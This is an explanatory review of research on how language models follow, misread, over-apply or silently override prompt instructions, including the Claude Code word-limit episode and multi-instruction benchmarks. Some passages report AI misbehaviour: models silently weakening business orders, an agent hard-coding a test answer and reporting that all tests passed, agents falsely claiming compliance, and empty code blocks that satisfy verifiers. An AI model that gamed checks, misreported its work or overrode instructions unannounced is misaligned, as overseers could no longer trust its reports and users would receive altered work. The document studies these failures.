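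Rana's task is hard because a ban on "Paris" rules out the only natural answer. Prohibitions work far better when the model can use other words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using five closely related ones. Gemma-3 4B, a smaller model than Rana's, avoided the five words and their variants in 34% of descriptions when the prompt didn't list them, and in 91% when it did. GPT-OSS-20B avoided them in 97% with reasoning on and 72% with it off. With reasoning on, its only violations were words that shared a root with a forbidden one.

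### Text between the prohibition and the answer

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear, and trying not to made the thought harder to avoid. Psychologists call this ironic rebound. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in nine open language models, using 5,000 prompts built from a template. One prompt asks for a text about farm animals and adds "Do not mention sheep". Up to 1,024 tokens of filler follow, which can be related text about farm animals, grammatical text with little content, or repetition of what came before. The researchers then measured the probability of "sheep" as the next token, without having the model generate any text.

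They found rebound right after the prohibition in eight of the models. Related text generally produced the strongest effect and repetition the weakest. The paper's abstract also says that longer filler intensifies rebound, but its detailed results show the effect falling to half its peak within the shortest quarter of filler lengths in those eight models. (How adherence changes over long conversations is a separate matter.)

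The choice of baseline also weakens the result. The main figures compare the forbidden word's probability soon after the prohibition with its probability after the longest filler. A model that tends to repeat recent words would show the same pattern whether the prompt said "do not mention sheep" or "mention sheep". Several of the nine models, such as GPT-2, were also never trained to follow instructions.

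Mann and colleagues then disabled the more than 1,000 attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Heads are the separate units that make up each layer's attention. About 15 to 20 of them typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the first eight layers mostly lowered the forbidden word's probability, while the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17. Rana found the decisive differences in the last layers of a different model, with a larger contribution from the feed-forward parts. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both could be right, but together they don't yet establish a single mechanism.

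Of the nine models, only GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. Mann and colleagues suggest that the reason may be a larger share of synthetic training data, or its architecture. It also did very well at Taboo.

### Telling an agent not to repeat a failed call

Agents face a version of this problem whenever a tool call fails. The software normally copies the failed call word for word into the context, along with the error message, and asks the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested the effect on six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. In all six, including the failure in the context made the same call more likely. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

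Gumaan separated the effect of the call from that of the error message by replacing the error with a neutral note that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The increase was still 83% as large. The models were mostly copying text already in their context, and the information that the call had failed made little difference.

Gumaan then tried two remedies. The first was an instruction in the system prompt not to repeat a failed call. The second replaced the failed call in the context with a short description of what went wrong, such as a badly formatted argument.

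The paper reports the effects in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A change of x nats in a text's log-probability multiplies its probability by eˣ, where e is about 2.718.

- **The instruction** changed the log-probability of repeating the call by +0.07 nats. Since e^0.07 is about 1.07, the repeat became 7% more likely, but the 95% interval runs from 7% less likely to 23% more likely, so there was no measurable effect.
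- **The description** changed it by −13.22 nats, which divides the probability by about 550,000.

Suppose that a model would otherwise repeat the call with odds of 1 to 4, or 20% of the time. The instruction would leave the odds at about 1 to 3.7, and the description would reduce them to about 1 in 2.8 million. The second figure is so small partly because it is for repeating the whole call exactly, and modest changes at each token multiply together. The model could still make similar mistakes. Gumaan also tested a note that said only that attempt 1 had failed, and it worked about as well as the description, so the improvement came from removing the text of the call.

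The results were less dramatic when one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, worked freely on 24 tasks:

| Treatment of failed calls | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the context | 31% | 42% |
| Left in, plus "do not repeat" | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Deleted without a trace | 80% | 33% |

With so few tasks, the reductions in the second and third rows could be chance. Deleting the failure clearly made repetition worse. The model then received exactly the context that had led to the mistake, and because Gumaan had switched off random sampling, it wrote the same call again. The instruction had no measurable effect on repetition, but the agent solved more tasks with it, a statistically significant increase. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, though the instruction may have made the model more careful in general.

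Research on mechanisms relies on open models because it needs access to the weights, and running many tests inside a small model takes less compute. These three studies don't show that forbidden words prime a frontier model to the same degree. Gumaan found a milder effect in the larger models within each family. If the trend across all six models continued, the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on that estimate, which ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out.

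### Prohibitions on models from 2026

Freeburg's zeros for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 suggest that stronger models can obey a ban even on something they habitually do. Two studies from autumn 2026 instead tested whether a model follows the same requirement less often when it is worded negatively.

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for answers of an exact length, set between 5 and 12 words. The main results cover 11 models, including GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off and Claude Opus 4.8. Adherence was 49.5% for "Answer using exactly N words", 39.0% for "Do not use more or fewer than N words" and 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

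Two controls complicate the case against negative wording. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" scored 50.1%, slightly above the plain positive version. In a separate test on nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end scored 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the "avoid" wording and far below the 54.9% for the original. Sentence length and the position of the number evidently matter too, so a developer who rewrites a prohibition as a clumsy positive sentence may gain little.

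Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested coding agents on 86 tasks from real software projects. They added one instruction to the end of each project's configuration file, requiring a marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. A session counted as a success only if every such function had the marker. The table shows the success rates for four wordings of the instruction.

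| Model | "Add…" | "Add…, because…" | "If you add or modify…" | "Never… without…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The gap between "Add" and "Never" was not statistically significant for Opus 5. With Sonnet 5, a cheaper model from the same company, the negative wording scored 54 points lower. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence for each style, so the drop may be due to that particular sentence. "Never add a function without the comment" is also an indirect request to do something, which is different from banning a word the model tends to write.

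Prohibitions can even override positive instructions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models sets of instructions that no single reply could fully satisfy. When a prohibition conflicted with a requirement, the models dropped the requirement.

Guides to prompting often recommend positive wording. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) points out that "Do not make the answer verbose" names a failure without setting a target, while a request for three bullets of under twenty words each sets one that anyone can check. It recommends saving prohibitions for hard limits, such as not running destructive commands without confirmation. This advice is not an experimental result, but *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) offers some experimental support. In that study, models played people with a given attitude to risk, and the role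 also affected their answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that stated where the attitude applied and what to do elsewhere prevented most of this spillover, while a bare prohibition prevented little. However, on one forced-choice task, the fuller instruction worked in only three of five cases.

When a prohibition covers specific text, software can enforce it by setting the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero as the model writes. In the Taboo experiment, this raised Gemma's compliance from 91% to 98.5%. Gumaan applied it to an agent's failed tool calls, and repeats fell from 31% of failed actions to 8%, but the agent solved 42% of its tasks, the same as before.

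## Instructions misread, over-applied or silently replaced

Suppose a travel company's assistant is asked to "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July" and returns an itinerary that never mentions visas. Several faults could explain the omission. The model may have misread the system prompt, applying "be concise" to warnings when the author meant it only for the prose. It may have over-applied an instruction, doing what the words required but damaging something the author cared about more. For example, it may have followed a 100-word limit that left no room for the visa reminder. Or it may have silently overridden a clear instruction to include the reminder, weakening it or leaving it out without telling anyone.

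The traveler sees the same itinerary whichever failure occurred, so a developer has to change the prompt and run it again to find out which one it was. If the model misread "be concise", a fuller instruction such as "be concise, but always give entry requirements" should bring the reminder back. If it applied a word limit too strictly, the itinerary will be within the limit, and deleting the limit should restore the reminder.

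Clearer wording should not fix a silent override. One way to test for an override is to give the model two instructions that are equally clear and equally easy to carry out, only one of which its training might work against. If the model writes a 45-day payment term as ordered but changes a 10-day term to 30 days, the cause is evidently not a misunderstanding of payment terms. Repeated runs also help, because an instruction the model merely lost track of should be missed more or less at random, while an override should keep changing the text in the same direction.

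Checking only whether the task was completed would miss most of these faults. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, added instructions about behavior to tasks that a reference model could already solve. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent broke an instruction but passed every other check.

### Gaps in the wording

"Be concise" can be read in several ways. In the travel prompt, it could mean that the model should cut filler but keep every useful fact, in which case a 600-word itinerary is fine. It could also mean that the whole reply should be short, in which case the model has to guess what to leave out. It's also unclear whether the instruction covers questions to the user. A model that skips asking about the budget is being concise, but another line in the prompt may tell it to clarify preferences. If the traveler mentions a severe nut allergy, the prompt's author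 would surely want a few extra sentences, but never wrote that exception down. Most authors don't choose among these readings, because a human colleague would pick a sensible one from context.

Political terms are even harder to interpret. Recent US regulation calls for models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and Neumann and colleagues, in their article on regulating prompts, ask what a regulator would have to check. Truth-seeking might require a model to give sources, separate fact from opinion, state its uncertainty, refuse false premises or present contested evidence, and a reply can easily do only some of these. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that even "be helpful" contains a judgment about whose perspective counts, and that even the choice between "must" and "should" can change how a model responds.

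In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang, Shi and colleagues measured how often models fill such gaps the way the prompt's author would want. They used 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. At least one of three human annotators had considered each requirement important. Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. Small programs or a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) then checked the replies against all 20.

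Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. Models did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and guessed 70.7% of them. They did worst on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a visa reminder for trips abroad, and guessed 22.9% of those.

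Models also met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts when those requirements were left unstated. Many lines in working prompts may therefore be redundant, at least until the model changes. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama-3 70B, and found that accuracy fell by more than 20% from one version to another on about 6% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim, so a developer who relied on that default would have seen the product change without editing the prompt. Stating every requirement is an obvious remedy, but models follow requirements less reliably as the list grows.

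These models are old, and results for current ones are more mixed in two benchmarks from November 2026. In *NIBench* (2026), agents analyzed brain scans in 56 tasks, with and without a written protocol. All 19 models scored lower without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the eight open-weight models lost 0.38 on average and the 11 closed ones 0.09, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra lost only about 0.05. In *SynthDCB* (2026), where agents control devices, leaving details implicit cut Astra's success rate from about 81% to 45%.

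The most likely explanation is that different kinds of information were missing. A neuroimaging researcher can reconstruct a missing protocol from the conventions of the field, and evidently a strong model can too. But even a skilled agent can't recover a detail that only the user knew, and *SynthDCB* still graded the agents against the original targets. Much of Astra's drop therefore reflects missing information rather than poor judgment.

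Models sometimes miss a requirement that any person would infer. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle in which someone wants to wash their car at a nearby car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. The person has to drive because the car must be there, but across six models, the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car did.

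When only the user has the missing detail, the model ought to ask for it. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Depending on the model, in 58.0% to 98.8% of cases it gave a substantive answer when it should have asked, declined or deferred. A system prompt that encouraged clarification helped only GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the models were small ones that newer releases have overtaken, and explicit instructions about when to ask seem to work much better now. In *MultiVerse*, GPT-6 Astra violated 1.1% of such instructions.

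### The 25-word limit in Claude Code

In spring 2026 Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for the release of Claude Opus 4.7. The new model wrote at length, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Among other remedies, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

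Anthropic was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. As part of this, it removed lines from the prompt to measure what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20, four days after releasing it.

The line can't have caused most of the complaints, which began in early March. Anthropic traced the earlier ones to two other changes, a lower default reasoning effort from March 4 and a bug introduced on March 26 that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

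Anthropic doesn't report how closely the models kept to the word limits. A test that checked only adherence would have counted short replies as a success, even though the code got worse. A 3% drop is also easy to miss. If an agent solves 70% of its tasks and a new line lowers that to 67%, a developer comparing independent runs would need about 3,750 runs with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A team that runs many evaluations will also see some scores fall by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation here because the same drop appeared in two models.

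Anthropic also doesn't explain how fewer words between tool calls led to worse code. One plausible explanation is that the 25-word cap removed some notes that would have guided the next edit, such as "the test fails because the date is in the wrong format". The models may also have misread the cap as applying to their private reasoning or to comments in the code. Comparing the lengths of the notes, reasoning and comments with and without the instruction would help show whether they did. The exception for tasks that need more detail covered only the final response, so a model following the instruction exactly could not write a longer note partway through a difficult task.

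Anthropic wrote the line for Opus 4.7, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also received it. Anthropic has since added guidance to its CLAUDE.md file to restrict model-specific changes to the model they target. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested whether models' reports change with the wording of a tool's description. In one condition, the system prompt told the model to base its reports only on task outcomes and to treat the tool's language about "strain or baseline" as cosmetic. Claude Opus 4.5 had used the tool 32 times without this instruction. With it, the model never used the tool in 10 runs, although the instruction didn't forbid it. The problem was visible in the count of tool calls but would not have been visible in the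 ratings alone.

### Silent overrides in business documents

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested whether models change orders they have understood. Each of 15 models received the same 145 work orders from 12 areas of business, for 2,175 runs. The orders included writing up negotiated payment terms, drafting an HR policy and updating an internal API. By AlShikh's standard, a model should write what the user requested or keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the main draft. Weakening or altering the order without flagging the change counted as a silent override.

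Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 62 of the 145 orders, or 42.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 43, or 29.7%. The other 13 models did it in 109 of 1,885 runs, or 5.8%. The highest rates among them were 13.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and the remaining 11 averaged about 4.5%. Leaving out incomplete runs raises the rates for the two Claude models to 46.3% and 35.8%.

The gap was widest in four areas:

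| Business area | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Deep HR | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Financial and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |

The 145 orders are spread over 12 areas, so each row is based on about a dozen orders and the differences between rows mean little. The overall gap between the Claude models and the others is far too large to be due to chance.

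How much the result matters depends on the grading. The abstract states the standard but not who applied it or how often graders agreed, and an override can be hard to tell from ordinary drafting. For example, an order might ask for a contract that charges 5% a month on late payments, and the draft might add "or the highest rate the law allows, if lower". A manager who wanted 5% would say this weakened the instruction, but a lawyer might consider it routine, since a court could otherwise strike out the clause. The other 13 models also had a fairly high rate in the legal category, so some of those orders probably prompt additions of this sort.

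Strict grading would raise every model's rate, though, and wouldn't by itself produce a sixfold gap. But it could affect what the gap means, because a model that habitually adds protective wording would score badly even if most of its additions were harmless. Halving a penalty both sides had agreed on is much worse, and a single rate doesn't distinguish the two. Grading each change by its practical effect would, especially if lawyers and HR managers did the grading without knowing which model had written the draft.

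AlShikh also has a commercial interest in the result, because he co-founded Writer, which sells its own language models to businesses and so competes with Anthropic. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study, but it doesn't explain a difference this large.

AlShikh then challenged 65 of the Claude overrides in four-turn conversations. In 75.4% of cases the model explicitly admitted that it had substituted its own judgment, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. The admissions are some evidence, though only limited evidence, that the model overrode the instruction rather than misread it, since a model that had misread it might be expected to point to its wording. A model under repeated accusation may agree because training has rewarded agreeable replies, and *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* found that changing the wording of a tool's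 description was enough to shift what three of four models reported. A useful control would be to accuse models of altering drafts that they had left unchanged, and count how many admit to it.

### Restating an instruction while breaking it

A model that correctly states its instructions may still not follow them, so asking it to state them is a weak test for a developer who suspects a misreading. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) shows this in 2,116 scored runs, which tested seven models on 38 research briefs from 24 scientific fields. Each brief set firm requirements and listed forbidden moves. When later messages pressed the models to improve their proposals, the proposals grew more complex and met fewer of the requirements.

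Kruthof also had the models restate the brief. According to *Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Intern*, by Oerther, Oerther and Gadhamshetty, they frequently restated a requirement correctly while violating it. Checkpoints during the conversation reduced the problem without eliminating it.

If a model restates an instruction correctly, the instruction is still in the context window and the model can retrieve it, but the model may still have misread it. A model can repeat "use low-cost equipment" word for word and still propose a $40,000 microscope, because the brief never defined "low-cost". A more informative test is to describe the microscope in a separate conversation and ask whether it satisfies the brief. If the model says no but had proposed the microscope, the fault lies somewhere between reading the instruction and writing the proposal.

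Oerther and colleagues suggest having a model paraphrase its most important instructions at the start of a session. They also suggest a "tripwire", an instruction such as "write in plain language" whose violation a user would notice at once. A violation would warn the user that the model may have stopped following other instructions too. They call the tripwire an untested heuristic, and they note in their table of outcomes that passing the opening check does not establish whether the model will follow the instructions later.

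The policies that models state for themselves have the same weakness. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked models what they would refuse and then tested them. In 82% of the violations it recorded, a model had said it would refuse a type of request unconditionally and then complied. The benchmark may have misclassified some of these requests. In one example, GPT-4.1 had said it would never help with burglary, and its supposed violation was advising a user who wanted to convince a neighbor that part of the neighbor's yard belonged to the user. Few people would call that burglary, though it is dishonest.

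### Judgment and disclosure

Developers have good reason not to want purely literal models, since no prompt anticipates everything. Anthropic has replaced many of the fixed rules in Claude Code's prompt with appeals to the model's judgment. OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised Spec makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes this as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

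The Spec limits how far a model may depart from literal instructions, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret sending it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. The Spec applies the same approach to instructions from developers, and therefore to system prompts.

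OpenAI's explanation of its approach to the Model Spec gives a political reason for this restraint. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions for an enormous number of people. AlShikh's example of negotiated payment terms suggests a more practical reason, which is that the user, unlike the model, was in the negotiation. A harsh-looking deadline may be what the other side offered in return for a discount, so a softened draft misstates the agreed deal, and someone may sign it without noticing.

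But a user's instructions can also be wrong in ways the user hasn't noticed. The post *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes an evaluation that puts agents in a simulated business and gives them instructions that would ordinarily be fine but, in that situation, would require them to break the EU's AI Act or its data protection law, so an agent that follows every instruction fails. AlShikh's study assumes that its instructions are lawful, but in employment, health and finance, whether an instruction is lawful can depend on the country, which the instruction may not mention.

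AlShikh's results may be connected to how Anthropic trains Claude, but nobody has tested this. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which introduces the document describing the values and behavior Anthropic wants from the model, emphasizes explaining intentions and the reasons behind them. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's focus on character with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. A model trained toward good character might well be quicker to soften a harsh HR policy. But the two companies' models differ in many other ways, so a test would need to train the same model separately on each document and compare the drafts.

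Flagging the problem gives users most of what each side wants. The model writes the 10-day payment term as ordered and notes, outside the draft, that the term may be unenforceable in some places. If it won't write the clause, it says so. The user gets the warning and still makes the decision. This is AlShikh's standard for a passing response and, in Mowshowitz's reading of the Spec, OpenAI's position too.

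Models vary greatly in whether they silently replace an instruction. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and a test that contradicted it. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the specification in all 120 attempts, for example by adding a line that returned the expected answer for the exact input in the test. Gemini reported that all tests had passed and never mentioned the contradiction. Kimi K3 broke the specification in 83 attempts, but in 70 of those it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. The code in those 70 attempts was still wrong, but a programmer who read Kimi's report would know what to fix.

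*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) classified the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. The models that broke rules most often also tended to disclose it least, so developers can't rely on those models to report their violations. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) found that five small and mid-sized models acknowledged a conflict between instructions when asked about it but often didn't mention it while doing the task.

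Flags have drawbacks. They lengthen replies, which may conflict with an instruction to be concise, and a user who gets a warning on every draft will soon stop reading them. If software sends a model's draft straight to a customer with nobody reading it first, a note above the draft is either lost or, worse, sent along with it. A developer can give the model a separate field for reporting departures from the order and have the software hold any draft where that field isn't empty. This catches only the changes that the model reports, so someone still has to compare a sample of the drafts with the original orders.

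## Many instructions in one prompt

A system prompt may contain dozens or hundreds of instructions, and a model can fail to follow one simply because there are so many others. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to check thousands of responses against every instruction. That is too much work for people, and judge models make too many mistakes, so most of the research uses instructions that a short program can check.

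### Checking responses with verifiers

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark that most later work builds on. It has 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas, or mentioning "AI" at least three times. Each type has a verifier, a small program that checks whether a response satisfies the instruction. Each of the 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with a few of these instructions. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) later raised the number of instructions to ten per prompt.

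A verifier checks only whether a response follows an instruction literally. If a prompt asks for an email ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a simple text comparison fails the response because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser score. They try every combination of removing formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and pass the response if any version passes. This score can wrongly pass an overlong response, because removing a line can bring it under its word limit.

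Models can also satisfy a verifier without doing anything useful. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, 82% of the responses that passed an instruction to include code blocks did so with empty ones.

Judge models can be much further off. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to ten instructions for text and six for code. According to the review of earlier work in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a judge model rated 65.7% of responses as satisfying all ten instructions, while the verifiers put the figure at 21.3%.

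### Follow rate and perfect-response rate

There are two common ways to turn these checks into a score. The follow rate is the share of individual instructions satisfied, averaged over responses. The perfect-response rate is the share of responses that satisfy every instruction at once. For m responses to prompts with k instructions each, let s(i, j) be 1 if response i satisfies instruction j and 0 if it doesn't. Then

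follow rate = (sum of all s(i, j)) / (m × k)

perfect-response rate = (number of responses i with s(i, 1) = s(i, 2) = … = s(i, k) = 1) / m

In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions in IFEval, but only 76.9% of its responses followed every instruction in the prompt. This gap widens quickly as prompts include more instructions. If a model follows each of 20 instructions 96% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all 20 in only about 44% of its responses (0.96²⁰).

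So the perfect-response rate may fall only because there are more instructions to miss. If the instructions are equally hard on their own, a drop in the follow rate means that either they interfere with one another or the model can't handle so many at once, because adding independent instructions wouldn't change the average.

The share of responses that follow every instruction also depends on whether failures are independent. With the same 96% follow rate, that share could be as high as 96% if all the failures fell in the same few responses, or as low as 20% if no response had more than one.

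In Harada and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time on average. Given ten instructions, it followed each one 85% of the time on average and followed all ten in 21% of responses. If it had still followed each instruction 94% of the time, about 54% of responses would have followed all ten. So roughly half of the fall from 94% to 21% comes from having to follow ten instructions at once, and the rest comes from the model following each one less often.

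Success rates vary widely between instructions, which the average doesn't show. Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given one instruction at a time, always included a title when told to, but hit a character-count target only 62% of the time. Other instructions became hard to follow only when combined with more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style instruction, but 2% of the time when it was given five others as well. The five included a license notice and a description of each function, which probably added long lines of text.

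### Stacks of up to 20 instructions

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) measured the decline in three more recent models. They wrote 24 instructions on matters such as format, length, wording and sources, and dropped two that only a judge model could grade. They then drew random stacks of 1 to 20 instructions from the remaining 22. At each stack size, every model answered 10 requests for advice under each of 30 stacks. The table gives the follow rates.

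| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% |

The three models are almost identical up to five instructions, so a test with short prompts would not have revealed that GPT-5-mini was about to collapse. The ranking also depends on the task. With 20 instructions on programming problems, GPT-5-mini satisfied 44% and Sonnet 45%, while Gemini was last at 34%. (Having another model rewrite the stack first helped mainly the weaker models.)

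No model could have scored 100% on the larger stacks, because Anand and Chattaraj didn't remove contradictory combinations. Among the 231 possible pairs of their 22 instructions, they identified 15 that are impossible to satisfy together. Nine of the 15 involve an instruction to reply in JSON, a strict data format with no place for Markdown headings or a separate closing line. Another pairs "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words".

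This list gives a rough ceiling for the largest stacks. A model given 20 of the 22 instructions can satisfy at most 16 to 18, depending on which two are missing. If the stack includes the JSON instruction, the model has to ignore it to reach that ceiling, because obeying it lowers the ceiling to between 10 and 12. Sonnet's 60% therefore looks less poor, but GPT-5-mini's 20% is far below even the lower ceiling.

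### What the conflict map explains

For each pair, Anand and Chattaraj compared how often a model satisfied both instructions with how often it would have done so if they were independent:

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

A negative number means the two instructions conflict in practice. For example, Sonnet always wrote exactly five bullet points when told to, and always included an "Assumptions" section when told to, but it never did both together, even though it could have put two of the five bullets in that section. The instructions in some pairs helped each other, most often when one was to name sources. The paper suggests that a required section gives the model somewhere to put the sources.

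Of the 216 pairs that a model could satisfy, 26 (12%) conflicted significantly in Sonnet's responses. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, which doesn't contain 12%, so one of these figures must be wrong or the interval must describe something else. The counts for Gemini (34 pairs) and GPT-5-mini (23) suggest that the true share is around a tenth to a sixth. The paper seems to have used only about 20 responses per pair, since its published rates are all multiples of 5%.

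The paper's main example is a single response by GPT-5-mini to a stack of eight instructions. The model replied with a 29-word JSON object that stayed under 50 words, mentioned a year and used the word "therefore", so it satisfied four. It failed the other four:

- end with a line beginning "Summary:"
- include an "Assumptions" heading
- start with a title of at most ten words
- write entirely in lowercase

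Anand and Chattaraj blame all four failures on the choice of JSON, but by their own list, JSON made only the first two unavoidable. JSON allows line breaks, so the model could have kept the first line short, and it doesn't require capital letters.

Conflicts between pairs of instructions can't explain the whole decline. The paper's abstract presents them as the driver, but GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts of the three models and declined the most. According to a note in the appendix, however, the accumulation of instructions caused that model's collapse.

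*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* provides more direct evidence for accumulation because it removed contradictory combinations before testing. Its software drew sets of up to 12 instructions from 36 types and discarded any set that no response could satisfy. It discarded about 98% of the 12-instruction sets, which suggests that large sets of random instructions usually contain contradictions.

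The follow rate fell anyway. Averaged over 15 models, it closely matched

follow rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

for k instructions, so each extra instruction cut the average success rate by about 8% of its previous value. At eight instructions, models satisfied 41% of them individually and all eight in 5.7% of responses. (Independent failures at a uniform 41% would give less than 0.1%, so most of the perfect responses presumably came from a few strong models.) The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% perfect responses at seven instructions. Twelve of the 15 did so at three or fewer.

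Failures within a response were nearly independent. The average correlation between two instructions' failures was 0.07, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always fail together. The highest correlations came from instructions that depend on the same feature, such as two that both fail when the model writes one sentence too many. Only one pair in 601 had a clearly negative correlation. This suggests that removing contradictions from a long prompt won't restore the follow rate of a short one. It doesn't refute the conflict map, which compares each pair's results with each instruction's success rate on its own and includes combinations that this study would have excluded.

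How well an instruction holds up among others also depends on its kind. In sets of eight or more instructions, models followed a ban on a word 89% as often as when it was the only instruction. Success rates for instructions about structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs, declined twice as fast as for those about wording. A model only has to include a required word once, but it has to keep track of a paragraph count until the end of the response.

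Some failures that look like overload may be a side effect of the test. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its output limit was raised from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, because it had been reaching the limit before it finished reasoning. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed some prompts whose instructions could all be followed together, and about half of those failures were refusals.

### Format and placement

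Developers often debate whether to write a long list of instructions in Markdown or plain text. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested this with lists of 10 to 160 instructions for a short essay. Every list included the same five instructions: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Eliav wrote each list as Markdown, plain text, prose and a table, and put it either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The results table gives the rates of perfect responses for all formats and placements combined, each based on 160 responses.

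| Model | 10 instructions | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
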